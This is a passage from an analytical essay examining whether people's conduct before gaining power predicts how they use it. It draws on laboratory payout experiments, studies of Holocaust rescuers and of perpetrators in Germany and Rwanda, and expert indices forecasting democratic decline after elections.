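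Each leader then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen 72 of them got two more followers in the second stage and a fourth, greedier option in the third. Among these 72, the estimated share who made an antisocial choice in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. Among the other leaders, the shares were 14, 13 and 15 per cent.

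Many leaders also broke the rule they had endorsed. Among leaders who had not approved of the antisocial option, 47 per cent of those with low power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power.

The low-power leaders had fifteen chances to take money without punishment, and they were no greedier at the end than at the beginning. They showed no sign of the habituation discussed earlier, at least within a single session.

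### What the honesty scores predicted

This study comes closest to testing whether people's conduct under low stakes predicts their conduct under power. The researchers had a measure of the students' honesty from before they had any power, and then gave some of them extra power by lottery.

Leaders with higher honesty scores made fewer antisocial choices in the first stage, with a standardised coefficient of −0.33. If we treat that as a correlation, the higher-scoring of two leaders would behave better about 61 times in 100. The real figure is probably lower, because the statistical model removes some of the chance variation in people's choices.

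Bendahan and colleagues also expected extra power to corrupt honest leaders less than less honest ones, as the trait view predicts. They found no such difference and concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power".

Despite this, honesty scores may still be useful for choosing leaders. If power makes everyone worse by a similar amount, honest leaders still end up better than the rest, as in the "power corrupts" column of the earlier table about Ada, Ben and the others.

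I would not lean too heavily on the missing difference, however.

Only 72 leaders got extra power, and a study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between honest and dishonest leaders. Extra power did have more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone, but that result also needs replication.

Nor did anyone take the power away and test the leaders again, so the experiment can't show whether they had changed.

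### The same game in another laboratory

Giurge and colleagues repeated the first of these games with 149 student leaders at another European university and reported how many chose each option, so the two experiments can be compared.

| Leader's position | Antisocial choices, Bendahan and colleagues (estimated) | Antisocial choices, Giurge and colleagues (counted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
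| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having an extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having extra followers did so only in the first. The reason for the effect of extra followers is unclear, because three followers lost 20 points each where a single follower would have lost 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that some leaders may have thought it less bad to take a little from several people.

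The effect of the extra option is more reliable, but it partly reflects temptation, since the new option tripled what a leader could gain. The extra option also made an antisocial choice more likely for anyone who wasn't paying attention, because someone choosing at random would pick an antisocial option a third of the time from three options and half the time from four. So the best-supported finding is that people take more when they have the discretion to take more. It is much less certain whether control over more people makes them behave worse.

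Giurge and colleagues also used the game to study moral reasoning. After the leaders learned their role, but before they chose the payouts, the researchers asked them to think through three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose to a patient in pain. They used a standard scoring system to measure how much weight each leader gave to principles of justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, about half a standard deviation.

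This drop in principled reasoning looks more like corruption than anything in the payout decisions. The leaders had nothing to gain from their views about the doctor, so power was not just freeing them to act on greed. But there was only suggestive evidence that the drop led to more selfish choices, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the session.

### Experiments in which power brought out differences

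Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to Caro's in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's *moral identity*, meaning how important it is to them to be, for example, caring, fair and generous. In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time when they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 supposedly shared with others. Taking more points gave them a better chance of winning $100 in a lottery, which would be called off if people took too many.

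Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Writing about power therefore made some students greedier and others more restrained. If the two groups were about the same size, it had no effect on the average number of points taken.

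The first group of students showed no link between moral identity and greed. This supports the idea that power reveals differences that do not show in conduct without it. But a questionnaire had already detected those differences, so a town that asked the right questions might have learned something it could not learn from conduct alone.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a survey of 173 working adults, who reported whether they had cheated their employers. They did not assign power at random in this survey, and people who like to describe themselves as moral may also be less willing to admit to cheating.

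In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared people with a *communal* orientation, who respond to what others need, with people with an *exchange* orientation, who expect favours to be returned. The researchers brought power to mind with words in one study and with cues in the surroundings in two others. Communal people then behaved more responsibly, while exchange-oriented people pursued their own interests.

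Both sets of results fit the view that power reveals character, but participants in both mostly felt or imagined power rather than holding it. When Bendahan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with real power and real money, honesty made no detectable difference to how people responded. These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, since honesty and moral identity are different traits and the games also differed. But the evidence that power reveals character comes mainly from the weaker kind of experiment, without real power.

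### What the pooled results show

In *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), Tyler Sabey and colleagues pooled 1,712 effects from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, to test the theory by Keltner and colleagues described earlier. They found it well supported. Power was linked more strongly to the pursuit of rewards than to reduced caution, and it seemed to influence behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking.

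These findings don't show that power makes people morally worse, because unrestrained behaviour includes speaking up in a meeting as well as harassing a colleague. In W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey says that the research links power to both helping and aggression, and compares power to caffeine, which enhances "what would normally be there". That interpretation is reasonable, but these averages don't establish it, because the same people might become both more helpful and more aggressive.

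Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 effects from 48 papers on whether momentary power makes people more or less likely to help, give or cooperate. They found no overall effect. Experiments that asked people to recall having power had similar results to those that assigned people to positions, so the weakness of the recall method does not explain the finding.

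The effect of power depended on whether other people could see the act. People with power behaved better than people without it in public, by 0.75 standard deviations, and worse in private, by 0.37, although the private estimate is just compatible with no difference. If one person with power and one without were picked at random, the person with power would be more generous about 70 times in 100 in public and about 40 times in 100 in private.

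If this is right, the public conduct of someone who already has a little power is a poor guide to what she does in private. A deputy treasurer may be generous at council meetings to protect her reputation. She would then be concealing how she acts in private, and the conduct the town sees would mislead it.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Only ten effects involved visible acts. Four of these, including the three largest, come from a thesis and a paper whose experiments have the same numbers of participants and the same proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. By contrast, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power promoted helpful behaviour more than status did, even though the paper covers only acts that could not improve the person's status.

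*Power, Reputation, and Cooperation* (Imada, 2022) reports three experiments in which making people feel powerful did not reduce their concern for their reputation. In other experiments, people cooperated more with group members who had power over them than with equals or subordinates. The town should therefore be wary of references from a candidate's superiors, as Caro's stories about Johnson and his "daddies" also suggest. People who have worked under the candidate have seen something closer to how she would behave in office.

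### The Stanford prison study

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on power and one of the least informative. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo paid about two dozen male students to live in a mock prison at the university and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that ordinary people become cruel when given power.

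Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found, in the study mentioned earlier, that people who volunteer for a study of "prison life" are more aggressive than other volunteers. This suggests that guards drawn from a more typical group of students might not have gone so far. It does not explain why the guards behaved differently from the prisoners, since both groups had answered the same advertisement and were assigned their roles at random.

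Thibault Le Texier's 2019 criticism is more damaging. He found in the study's archives that the researchers had told the guards what kind of atmosphere they wanted, supplied some of the rules and urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo denied that this undermined his conclusions. But when researchers ask for harshness, their experiment tests obedience as well as the effect of power, and Milgram had already studied obedience with far more participants and better controls.

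Zimbardo described some guards in the Stanford prison experiment as cruel, others as strict but fair, and a few as kind, so even his own account does not show that power corrupts everyone. There were too few guards to tell whether their earlier conduct would have predicted how each one behaved.

### Minutes of power and years of power

Laboratory experiments imitate one part of real power well, the freedom to act without fear of punishment. Leaders in the payout games could take money from people who had no way to find out who had taken it. Few officials are so well protected from discovery. The experiments can therefore show what people do once the fear of punishment is gone. Many seem to take more, including many who had said that they shouldn't.

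These experiments leave out much of what comes with real power. Nobody flattered the leaders, and none of them had sought the job or could get an auditor dismissed. They were mostly students of about 21, and the worst they could do was cost other students a few dollars. Whether someone would take $8 from a stranger in a game may not predict whether they would steal from a pension fund.

Holding real office may also restrain people in ways that experiments do not. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 effects and distinguished between having a powerful position and feeling powerful. Holding a position made people feel powerful, which made them less restrained, but it also directly made them more restrained, possibly because real positions come with duties and attention. Experiments that create only the feeling of power would miss this direct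 effect and might exaggerate how much power reduces restraint.

Long tenure could have the opposite effect, through flattery and habituation, and fifteen decisions in one session can hardly test that. The result about options is probably the most useful one for the town, which can limit what a treasurer may do without a second signature. That limit should help whether power would corrupt her or only reveal what she was already like.

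## Who rescued and who killed in genocides

In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. A farmer at a roadblock had far more power than any leader in the payout games, because he could decide whether his neighbour lived. People who joined in the killing had little reason to fear punishment at the time, and they might get some of their victims' cattle or land. Few of these farmers had held power before, so people who knew them could judge them only by how they behaved when little was at stake.

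People who helped Jews in Poland, Serbia and the occupied parts of the Soviet Union risked the death penalty, according to an exhibition catalogue from ENRS (2024), a European remembrance network. Fogelman points out in *The Rescuer Self* that roundups happened too quickly for bystanders to think, let alone act. Someone who did nothing may therefore have been callous, frightened or too late to help.

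A genocide can combine all four of the changes that separate the chess club from the city: more to gain, less risk of punishment, control over other people, and pressure from above. This makes it hard to tell which of them caused the harm. But researchers can ask whether the people who rescued or killed differed from everyone else beforehand.

### What set rescuers apart

The best-known study of rescuers is *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner. Their team interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews, 126 who had lived under Nazi occupation but had not rescued Jews, and 150 survivors.

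Einolf (2010), in *Does extensivity form part of the altruistic personality?*, explains how the Oliners boiled down about 150 measurements to four factors. Rescuers scored higher on all of them: attachment to their families, friendships with Jews, broad social commitments and egalitarian values. The Oliners called the underlying disposition *extensivity*. Non-rescuers had moral commitments too, but confined them to relatives and members of their own groups, whereas rescuers felt responsible for strangers. (Friendship with Jews is only partly a matter of character, since it also depends on who lives nearby.)

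Einolf examined whether extensivity matters in ordinary life, using a survey that asked American adults 19 questions about how obliged they would feel to help various people, from their own children to strangers. Those who felt obliged to help a wider range of people were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity. An outlook associated with rescue under the Nazis is therefore also associated with small good deeds in peacetime, as the trait view predicts.

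Charity is still a poor predictor of rescue, because so few people rescued anyone. *Embracing the Other* (Oliner, Oliner and colleagues, 1992) estimates that rescuers made up no more than half of one per cent of the population under Nazi occupation. Even if one person in five was charitable and every rescuer came from that fifth, at least 39 out of 40 charitable people would have rescued nobody.

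Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley chose their comparison groups more carefully in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (2005). In 1991 they interviewed 80 rescuers who had moved to the United States or Canada, and 73 bystanders who had helped nobody, most of whom had lived next door to a rescuer or on the same street. They added 43 people from the same countries who had emigrated before the war and had never faced the choice. The table gives each group's average score on the seven scales. The last column converts the averages and their spread into the familiar bet about pairs, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

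| Trait | Rescuers | Bystanders | Prewar emigrants | Rescuer outscores bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic moral reasoning | 10.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 93% |
| Social responsibility | 34.3 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 92% |
| Empathy | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 87% |
| Willingness to take risks | 25.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 85% |
| Autonomy | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 78% |
| Sense of control over one's life | 36.4 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 71% |
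| Tolerance | 31.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 66% |

These differences are very large, and no result in the research on cheating or power comes close to 92 per cent. A statistical formula using only the seven scores correctly classified 84 per cent of the rescuers and 99 per cent of the others.

If the formula worked equally well on a population of 100,000 that included 500 future rescuers, it would pick out about 420 of them, along with roughly 900 people who would rescue nobody. About a third of those selected would be rescuers, compared with one in 200 in the whole population. That would be a remarkable forecast, but it depends heavily on the formula's 99 per cent accuracy for non-rescuers, which comes from only 112 people, one of whom it misclassified. If the true error rate for non-rescuers were 5 per cent, only about one in 13 of those selected would be a rescuer.

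The formula would probably classify other people less accurately. Midlarsky and colleagues tested it on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. They also compared only people who had saved lives with people who had helped nobody, and left out anyone in between.

The study's definition of a rescuer also partly determines its result. People counted as rescuers only if they had helped at great risk and without expecting a reward, which excluded those who hid Jews for money. The study can therefore show that unselfish rescuers have unselfish personalities, which is less surprising than finding that rescuers in general do.

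Timing is the most serious difficulty. The researchers measured these traits almost fifty years after the events, and hiding a fugitive for two years may change how a person sees strangers and himself. Midlarsky and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison with prewar emigrants, who never faced the choice, helps a little. The emigrants scored much closer to the bystanders than to the rescuers, so standing by does not seem to have made people far more callous. But no comparison group can show how rescuers would have scored in 1938.

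The researchers guarded against some distortions. They told participants that the study was about older European immigrants, and did not mention the war until after the personality questions. They also avoided rescuers who had already received honours or given interviews, since praise might have changed how they saw themselves. Even so, rescuers knew what they had done, so their answers about whether they care for people in trouble may partly reflect the rescue itself.

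Survivors named 115 rescuers, of whom the researchers found 85 alive and interviewed 80. Rescuers whom the Germans killed, or whose fugitives all died, were unlikely to be on the list. We therefore can't learn from this sample whether rescuers who were caught were more reckless or less competent than the rest.

A later study that seems to confirm the result probably isn't independent evidence. *Roots of Moral Courage* cites work by Fagin-Jones and Midlarsky in 2007 that classified 79 rescuers and 73 non-rescuers with 96 per cent accuracy, but the group sizes suggest that these were largely the same people as in the earlier study.

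### Being asked

The sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalyzed the Oliners' data in *The importance of being asked* (2000). They found that a direct request made rescue much more likely, and that few people who were asked refused.

The finding that nearly everyone who was asked to help said yes gives only limited support to situationism, because the people asking did not choose at random. Varese and Yaish found that they mostly approached people they knew, or used go-betweens they trusted, and conclude that rescuers had probably signalled their willingness beforehand. The difference between rescuers and bystanders may therefore have depended partly on character, even if most bystanders were never asked.

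Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 inhabitants would hide a fugitive if asked, and fugitives ask 20 people. If they choose at random, about two will agree. If they can judge who is willing well enough that nine in ten of the people they ask are, 18 will agree. Only two people then refuse, although 900 of the town's inhabitants would have. The other 82 people who would have agreed are never asked, and an interviewer forty years later will count them as non-rescuers.

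These 82 also have an untriggered disposition, but a good one. In *Altruism*, an earlier version of the paper, Varese and Yaish likewise conclude that people are capable of giving more help than they actually give. Comparisons between rescuers and non-rescuers may therefore underestimate how much character matters, because some non-rescuers had the right character but lacked the occasion to act on it.

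The fugitives had to judge people much as voters and employers do, but with their own lives at stake. They had seen how someone behaved as a neighbour or a customer and had to guess how he would behave when helping might get him killed. The low rate of refusal suggests that they guessed rather well. However, it makes their guesses look better than they were, because fugitives who chose badly might not have lived to be interviewed, and non-rescuers have good reason to forget that they turned someone away.

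Robert Braun emphasizes the role of networks. In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), he combined data on 93 per cent of Dutch Jews with the locations of churches. Jews were more likely to evade the Germans if they lived near a church of the local religious minority, which meant a Catholic church in mostly Protestant regions and a Protestant church in mostly Catholic ones.

Doctrine can't explain this pattern, because the same denomination protected more people where it was a minority. In *Protectors of Pluralism*, Braun gives two reasons. Members of a minority are more committed and keep to themselves, which makes it easier to run a secret organisation, and their leaders sympathise with other groups under attack. If he is right, a Catholic with a given character was more likely to hide someone if she lived among Protestants than among Catholics. In a lecture on how Jews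 tried to evade persecution, Fulbrook (2026) likewise emphasises local power structures and the sense of community.

Braun's data describe places, so they cannot show which members of a congregation took part. Not every rescuer needed a church. *Rescue*, an article by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes efforts ranging from large networks to isolated individuals. Neither family nor a network explains the conduct of Manya, an 11-year-old girl described by Midlarsky and colleagues. Her parents were antisemitic, but she hid a young Jewish man in the cellar of an abandoned building and brought him food, often her own, for two years.

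In 2018, Nicole Fox and Hollie Nyseth Brehm drew a mixed conclusion from interviews with people who had saved others during the Rwandan genocide. The rescuers spoke of religious faith and of parents or grandparents who had sheltered people in earlier violence, and also of ties to those in danger and practical matters, such as having somewhere to hide them. Their faith and upbringing would have been visible years before the genocide. But plenty of churchgoing Rwandans killed, and interviews with rescuers alone cannot show how many non-rescuers also had devout parents.

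### The offer at Józefów

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is about the killers. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp addressed the nearly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 outside the Polish village of Józefów. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg whom the army considered too old to be of use. Trapp told them to round up the village's Jews, set aside the men who could work and shoot the rest. He then offered, unusually, to let any of the older men who did not feel up to it step out.

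About a dozen did. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. By the end of its time in Poland, it had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and had put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided the shooting, more than had accepted the offer. Some, for instance, asked a sergeant for another job once the killing had begun. Trapp did not punish them. According to Browning, no defence lawyer after the war could document a case of a German suffering dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks most of the men took part because they were reluctant to look weak or to leave the killing to comrades, and because they deferred to authority in the way Milgram had studied.

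He also thinks that killing changed them. Józefów left many of the men shaken and angry, but officers later had no trouble getting volunteers to hunt down Jews hiding in the forests. This looks like the habituation that researchers did not detect in a single session of the payout games, although the later operations also differed in other ways. In some of them, for example, non-German auxiliaries took over much of the shooting.

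Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogation records and came to a very different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they believed it was right. In his account, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and the regime only had to release it. As evidence he cited cruelty that nobody had ordered, photographs the killers took as souvenirs, and how few accepted Trapp's offer.

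Much of the dispute between Browning and Goldhagen concerns how to treat the testimony. Browning relied mainly on the statements of 210 men, most of whom spoke to West German investigators in the 1960s. The men had good reason to play down hatred of Jews, because German law counted racial hatred among the base motives that could make a killing murder. Goldhagen therefore discarded statements in which a man excused himself, unless other evidence supported them. Browning objected that this rule excludes nearly all the evidence of reluctance before anyone has weighed it.

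Browning also pointed to 14 men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion. They had not grown up in the political culture that Goldhagen blamed, but they seem to have behaved much like the Germans around them. However, the evidence of what they did is limited and comes largely from men who had reason to say little.

Browning blames pressures that acted on the whole battalion, and Goldhagen blames beliefs that he thinks most Germans shared. Both accounts explain why there was so much killing, but neither helps much in predicting which individuals would refuse. Goldhagen's account resembles Caro's claim that power reveals character, applied to a nation instead of a person. If Goldhagen is right, a policeman's conduct on his beat in Hamburg would still have misled people, because most of his neighbours shared his views and had no reason to see them as a warning.

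The refusers do not form an obvious type either. The best-known is Heinz Buchmann, a lieutenant who ran a family timber business and told his superiors that he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children. He had joined the Nazi party in 1937, so party membership would have wrongly predicted that he would take part. Buchmann later said that he was able to refuse because he was a reserve officer with a business to go back to, whereas his fellow officers were young career policemen who wanted promotion. He may have been modest, but he attributed his refusal to his circumstances rather than his character, which closely fits the situationist view.

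### Organisers, volunteers and conscripts

Nobody had picked the men of Battalion 101 for their zeal, but many other perpetrators had been committed Nazis long before the war, or had made careers in political violence, the police or the concentration camps. Michael Mann found this in a 2000 study of more than 1,500 biographies of people involved in the Nazi genocide. These perpetrators looked more like "real Nazis", in his phrase, than like ordinary Germans.

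This is the best evidence from genocide that conduct carries over to greater power. A man who beat up opponents in the street in 1931 and was running a killing site in 1942 had shown that he was violent before he had power. The regime promoted him because of that record, so selection explains part of the continuity.

Mann drew largely on people whom courts had tried after the war, and prosecutors pursue senior and notorious perpetrators. A reservist who shot people for an afternoon and then went home to Hamburg was far less likely to leave a biographical record. Browning studied a unit of such reservists, and Mann's sample contains relatively few of them, so the two findings don't really conflict.

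Starting with known killers and tracing their lives back also makes their early careers seem more ominous than they were. The Nazi party had about 850,000 members when Hitler took power in January 1933. If 100,000 of them later took part in murder (a figure chosen only for illustration), nearly nine in ten did not. Early party membership would have been a warning sign, but a poor basis for predicting what any particular member would do.

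The organisers might have shared a personality as well as their politics. When the Allies held the leading Nazis for trial at Nuremberg in 1945, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave them intelligence tests and asked what they saw in Rorschach inkblots. Kelley thought the defendants could have come from the upper ranks of business or politics in any country, while Gilbert saw serious disturbance. In the 1970s Molly Harrower mixed some of the defendants' records with those of other people, including clergymen and psychiatric patients, and experts who sorted them without knowing whose they were failed to pick out the Nazis.

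The inkblot results don't prove that the Nazi leaders were psychologically normal, though people often cite them as proof. Inkblots are a crude instrument, there were only about twenty defendants, and they took the tests as prisoners facing execution. The results do fit Mann's findings in one respect. The organisers shared a political history, which anyone could have read in their files, but no hidden flaw that a test could detect.

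Perpetrators can be sorted by how they came to take part. *Organisers* sought posts from which they could direct the killing or accepted them readily. *Volunteers* joined in when they could easily have stayed away. *Conscripts* took part because their unit or their neighbours did. Earlier conduct should best predict who became an organiser, because organisers' own ambitions and beliefs brought them to the job. It should be a much weaker predictor for conscripts, since the SS and police headquarters in Lublin decided which battalion went to Józefów. The rulers above all three groups belong to the study of politicians.

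People can move between these categories. At Józefów, most of the men were conscripts when Trapp began speaking, but some of them had become volunteers by the time of the forest hunts.

### Neighbours in Rwanda

Rwanda had organisers and militiamen too, but an unusually large number of civilians also killed close to home. Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence, or about one in six or seven adult Hutu men. Most did not take part, so character could have affected who did.

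For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide who had confessed. They were much like other Rwandan men in age, schooling, occupation and family life. Most said they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours. They said they had joined in less out of hatred than because of pressure from other Hutus and fear, during a civil war and after the president's assassination.

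A prisoner who wanted to seem like an ordinary man in a bad situation would probably give these answers. Rwandan law also offered shorter sentences for confession, and Straus's sample did not include organisers who denied everything or fled abroad. It over-represents followers, unlike Mann's court files, which over-represent leaders. Straus found that a small minority of attackers, often soldiers or militiamen, did a disproportionate share of the killing. If that minority had violent pasts, interviews mostly with other attackers would not show it.

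Omar McDoom avoided some of these problems by studying a whole community, including people who had not taken part. In a 2013 paper, he mapped the homes of 3,426 residents. Participants tended to live in the same household or neighbourhood as other participants, and a person's chance of taking part rose with the proportion of violent people around them. In later work on social networks, he found that participants also had more connections than non-participants, both overall and to other participants.

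He attributes the clustering mainly to social influence. For example, when a recruiter comes to the house and one brother goes, the other finds it hard to stay behind. Shared character could also explain the clustering among brothers, since they have the same parents and may have learned the same prejudices. It explains the clustering among neighbours less well, because they did not choose one another for their views on Tutsis.

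The finding about connections is a problem for anyone who relies on references. In peacetime, a well-known man with many friends and relatives, who turns up when the others do, would get an excellent reference. In 1994 those ties made him easier to recruit. Similarly, agreeable people gave stronger shocks in the French replication of Milgram's experiment. In both cases, a quality that serves people well in ordinary life may have helped to draw them into harming others.

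### People who killed and saved

Lee Ann Fujii and Aliza Luft found Rwandans who fit more than one of the categories of rescuer, bystander and killer. The studies discussed so far assigned each person to only one.

For *Killing Neighbors* (2009), Fujii interviewed people in two rural communities and in prisons. She focused on the lowest-ranking participants, whom she called "joiners". They went along with the killing when they were in a group, but a joiner who met a Tutsi friend while alone might warn him, hide him or let him pass. Personal ties also drew people into the killing, because local leaders recruited their own relatives and neighbours first.

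In a 2015 article, Luft examined how people moved between killing, refusing to kill and saving victims during the same few weeks. Some spared victims who could pay. Others saved people they had a personal bond with and killed others, or joined an attack because refusing would have drawn attention. Repeated killing could also numb them. Some men went out with the killers partly to protect a Tutsi wife or relative at home, because a household that stayed away from the attacks risked being searched.

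No one knows how many people both rescued and killed. A convicted killer has an interest in mentioning the neighbour he hid, and a survivor may have seen only the one act that saved her. But some of the cases are hard to dismiss, and even a moderate number would be a problem for research that classifies a person by a single act, because someone a survivor names as a rescuer could appear in another village's testimony as a murderer.

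These cases support situationism more than any other view. Doris could only infer that individuals were inconsistent, but Fujii's joiners show it directly, in situations where lives were at stake. The same man acted differently in the same month depending on whether his companions were watching.

A narrower version of the trait view is still defensible. A man who hides his friend and kills a stranger is loyal, and he may always be loyal. The Oliners would call his morality constricted, and they thought constricted morality distinguished non-rescuers from rescuers. On this reading, their most useful finding is that one should ask how far a person's kindness extends, since almost everyone is kind to somebody. But most observations of low-stakes conduct come from friends and colleagues, who see only how the person treats people like them.

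Acton's view that power corrupts explains brutalisation well, as with the policemen who volunteered for the forest hunts. It is harder to apply to someone who kills one day and saves a child two days later, because power would have to have corrupted him very unevenly. Caro's view that power reveals character is also hard to apply to him. He had the power of life and death on both days, and there is no obvious reason to think that only the killing revealed his character.

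### What better evidence would require

Nearly all of this research starts after the violence, with people who are already famous, convicted or grateful to a rescuer, and works backwards. To test whether earlier conduct predicts who rescues and who kills, a study would have to start with records from before the violence and follow everyone in them, including those who died.

Testing whether earlier conduct predicts who rescues and who kills would be difficult, if only because rescuers are so rare. If they make up half of one per cent of the population, a cohort of 10,000 people would contain about 50. Researchers would need to have measured all 10,000 before anyone knew that a genocide was coming, and then find out what each person did. They would also need to record who was asked for help and who was ordered to kill, so that they could distinguish refusal from a lack of opportunity.

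From 2002 to 2012, community courts in Rwanda tried about a million people for crimes committed during the genocide, many of them for theft and looting. If enough local records of earlier quarrels, thefts and assaults survive, researchers could compare them with the court records to check whether men with a bad reputation in 1990 were more likely to kill in 1994, and whether that was truer of leaders than of joiners. False accusations would be a problem, particularly against men who already had a bad reputation.

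Investigators in Germany drew up rosters of whole police battalions, and the personnel files of some members survive. Researchers could use these to compare the earlier disciplinary records of men who got out of the shooting with those of comrades in the same company, who had heard the same orders. This would hold most of the situation constant, so any difference would be fairly good evidence that low-stakes conduct helped predict who would avoid the shooting. But the refusers are hard to identify, because many slipped away quietly and what we know of them comes largely from what they told a prosecutor twenty years later.

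## Whether a politician's record before office predicts abuse of office

Politicians leave a long public record before they reach high office. In principle, researchers can take everyone who won an election, look up what they had said and done beforehand, and count how many went on to abuse the office. This was nearly impossible in studies of genocide. Most researchers have still judged politicians' earlier records with hindsight.

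Recent research mostly concerns one kind of abuse, in which an elected government dismantles the limits on its own power. It may fill the courts with loyalists, harass journalists or rewrite election law so that it can hardly lose.

### Four warning signs

In 1978 Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied how democracies collapse, proposed a "litmus test" for politicians whose loyalty to democracy was doubtful. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt turned it into four warning signs in *How Democracies Die* (2018). Linz thought such politicians are usually open about their views before they have power. If so, concealment is less of a problem with politicians than with a chess club treasurer, because politicians have to attract followers.

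In *Walking the Talk*, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024) ran the first worldwide test of the four signs. They used V-Party, a dataset for which 665 experts rated the parties that won more than 5 per cent of the vote in elections between 1970 and 2019. The experts judged each party as it was before a given election, and usually at least four answered each question. The table shows the weight of each sign in the resulting Anti-Pluralism Index.

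| Warning sign | What Levitsky and Ziblatt look for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak commitment to democratic rules | Willingness to violate the constitution, attempts to discredit elections | 2 |
| Tolerance of political violence | Ties to armed gangs, praise for attacks on opponents | 1 |
| Readiness to restrict civil liberties | Threats of legal action against critics, praise for repression | 1 |
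| Denial that opponents are legitimate | Claims that rivals are criminals or foreign agents | 0.5 |

For civil liberties, the index uses a narrower question, about whether the majority should get its way even if that violates the rights of minorities. The formula is

index = 1 − Φ((2P + V + M + D/2) / 4.5)

P is the party's commitment to the democratic process, V its rejection of violence, M its respect for minority rights and D its restraint towards opponents. Higher values of these four variables are better, and zero is roughly average. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, so the index always falls between 0 and 1. A party that is average on all four scores 0.5, and one that is one unit better on all four scores 0.16.

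Medzihorsky and Lindberg asked experts because official documents are misleading. In 2017 the manifesto of the far-right Alternative for Germany scored 4.08 on a standard measure of favourable references to democracy, against 0.74 for Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats. On the expert-based index, a party above 0.43 counts as anti-pluralist. The Christian Democrats scored 0.05 in 2017, the US Republicans 0.69 in 2016, and Jair Bolsonaro's party in Brazil 0.95 in 2018.

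### Hits, false alarms and misses

Medzihorsky and Lindberg then looked at 771 elections in democracies and recorded whether the country was in substantial democratic decline the following year. They defined substantial decline as a fall of more than 10 per cent in a widely used index of electoral democracy, either within one year or over consecutive years.

| Party that won or kept power | No decline | Decline | Total |
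|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralist | 542 | 36 | 578 |
| Anti-pluralist | 137 | 56 | 193 |
| All | 679 | 92 | 771 |

Decline followed 29 per cent of anti-pluralist victories and 6 per cent of pluralist ones. The risk was nearly five times as high after an anti-pluralist victory, about the same ratio as for financial advisers with a record of misconduct. If we had treated every anti-pluralist victory as a forecast of decline, 137 of the 193 forecasts (71 per cent) would have been false alarms, and we would have missed 36 of the 92 declines (39 per cent).

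The correlation between the two kinds of party and the two outcomes is 0.30, the same figure Mischel gave as the ceiling for predicting conduct from one situation to another. Using the full range of scores instead of a cut-off improves the prediction. Given one election that preceded a decline and one that didn't, a model based on the index ranks them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 66% for a similar model based on how populist the parties were.

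If voters had rejected every anti-pluralist party, and decline had followed 6 per cent of all 771 elections, there would have been about 48 declines instead of 92. This estimate is optimistic, because a country that nearly elects such a party probably has other troubles, but even so about half the declines would still have happened.

Silvio Berlusconi's party scored 0.72 before he won in 2001, but this was a false alarm, because Italy's institutions stayed mostly intact while he was in office. The Bulgarian party GERB was a miss. It scored 0.13 when it won in 2009, and then put loyalists in charge of media outlets, the council that supervises judges, and anti-corruption agencies. A stricter cut-off would not help much, because the typical false alarm scored 0.68 and the typical correct warning scored only 0.77.

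An earlier version of Lührmann, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2021) claimed that one can identify dangerous parties with "surprisingly high precision". The published article says "relatively well", which is closer to the truth, since precision, the share of alarms that prove correct, was 29 per cent.

These figures also mix new governments with re-elected ones. Turkey's ruling party scored the maximum of 1.0 in 2018, when it had already governed for more than fifteen years. Someone who predicts further abuse from that record relies only on temporal stability. Medzihorsky and Lindberg also fitted their models to new governments alone, but the 29 per cent figure covers both.

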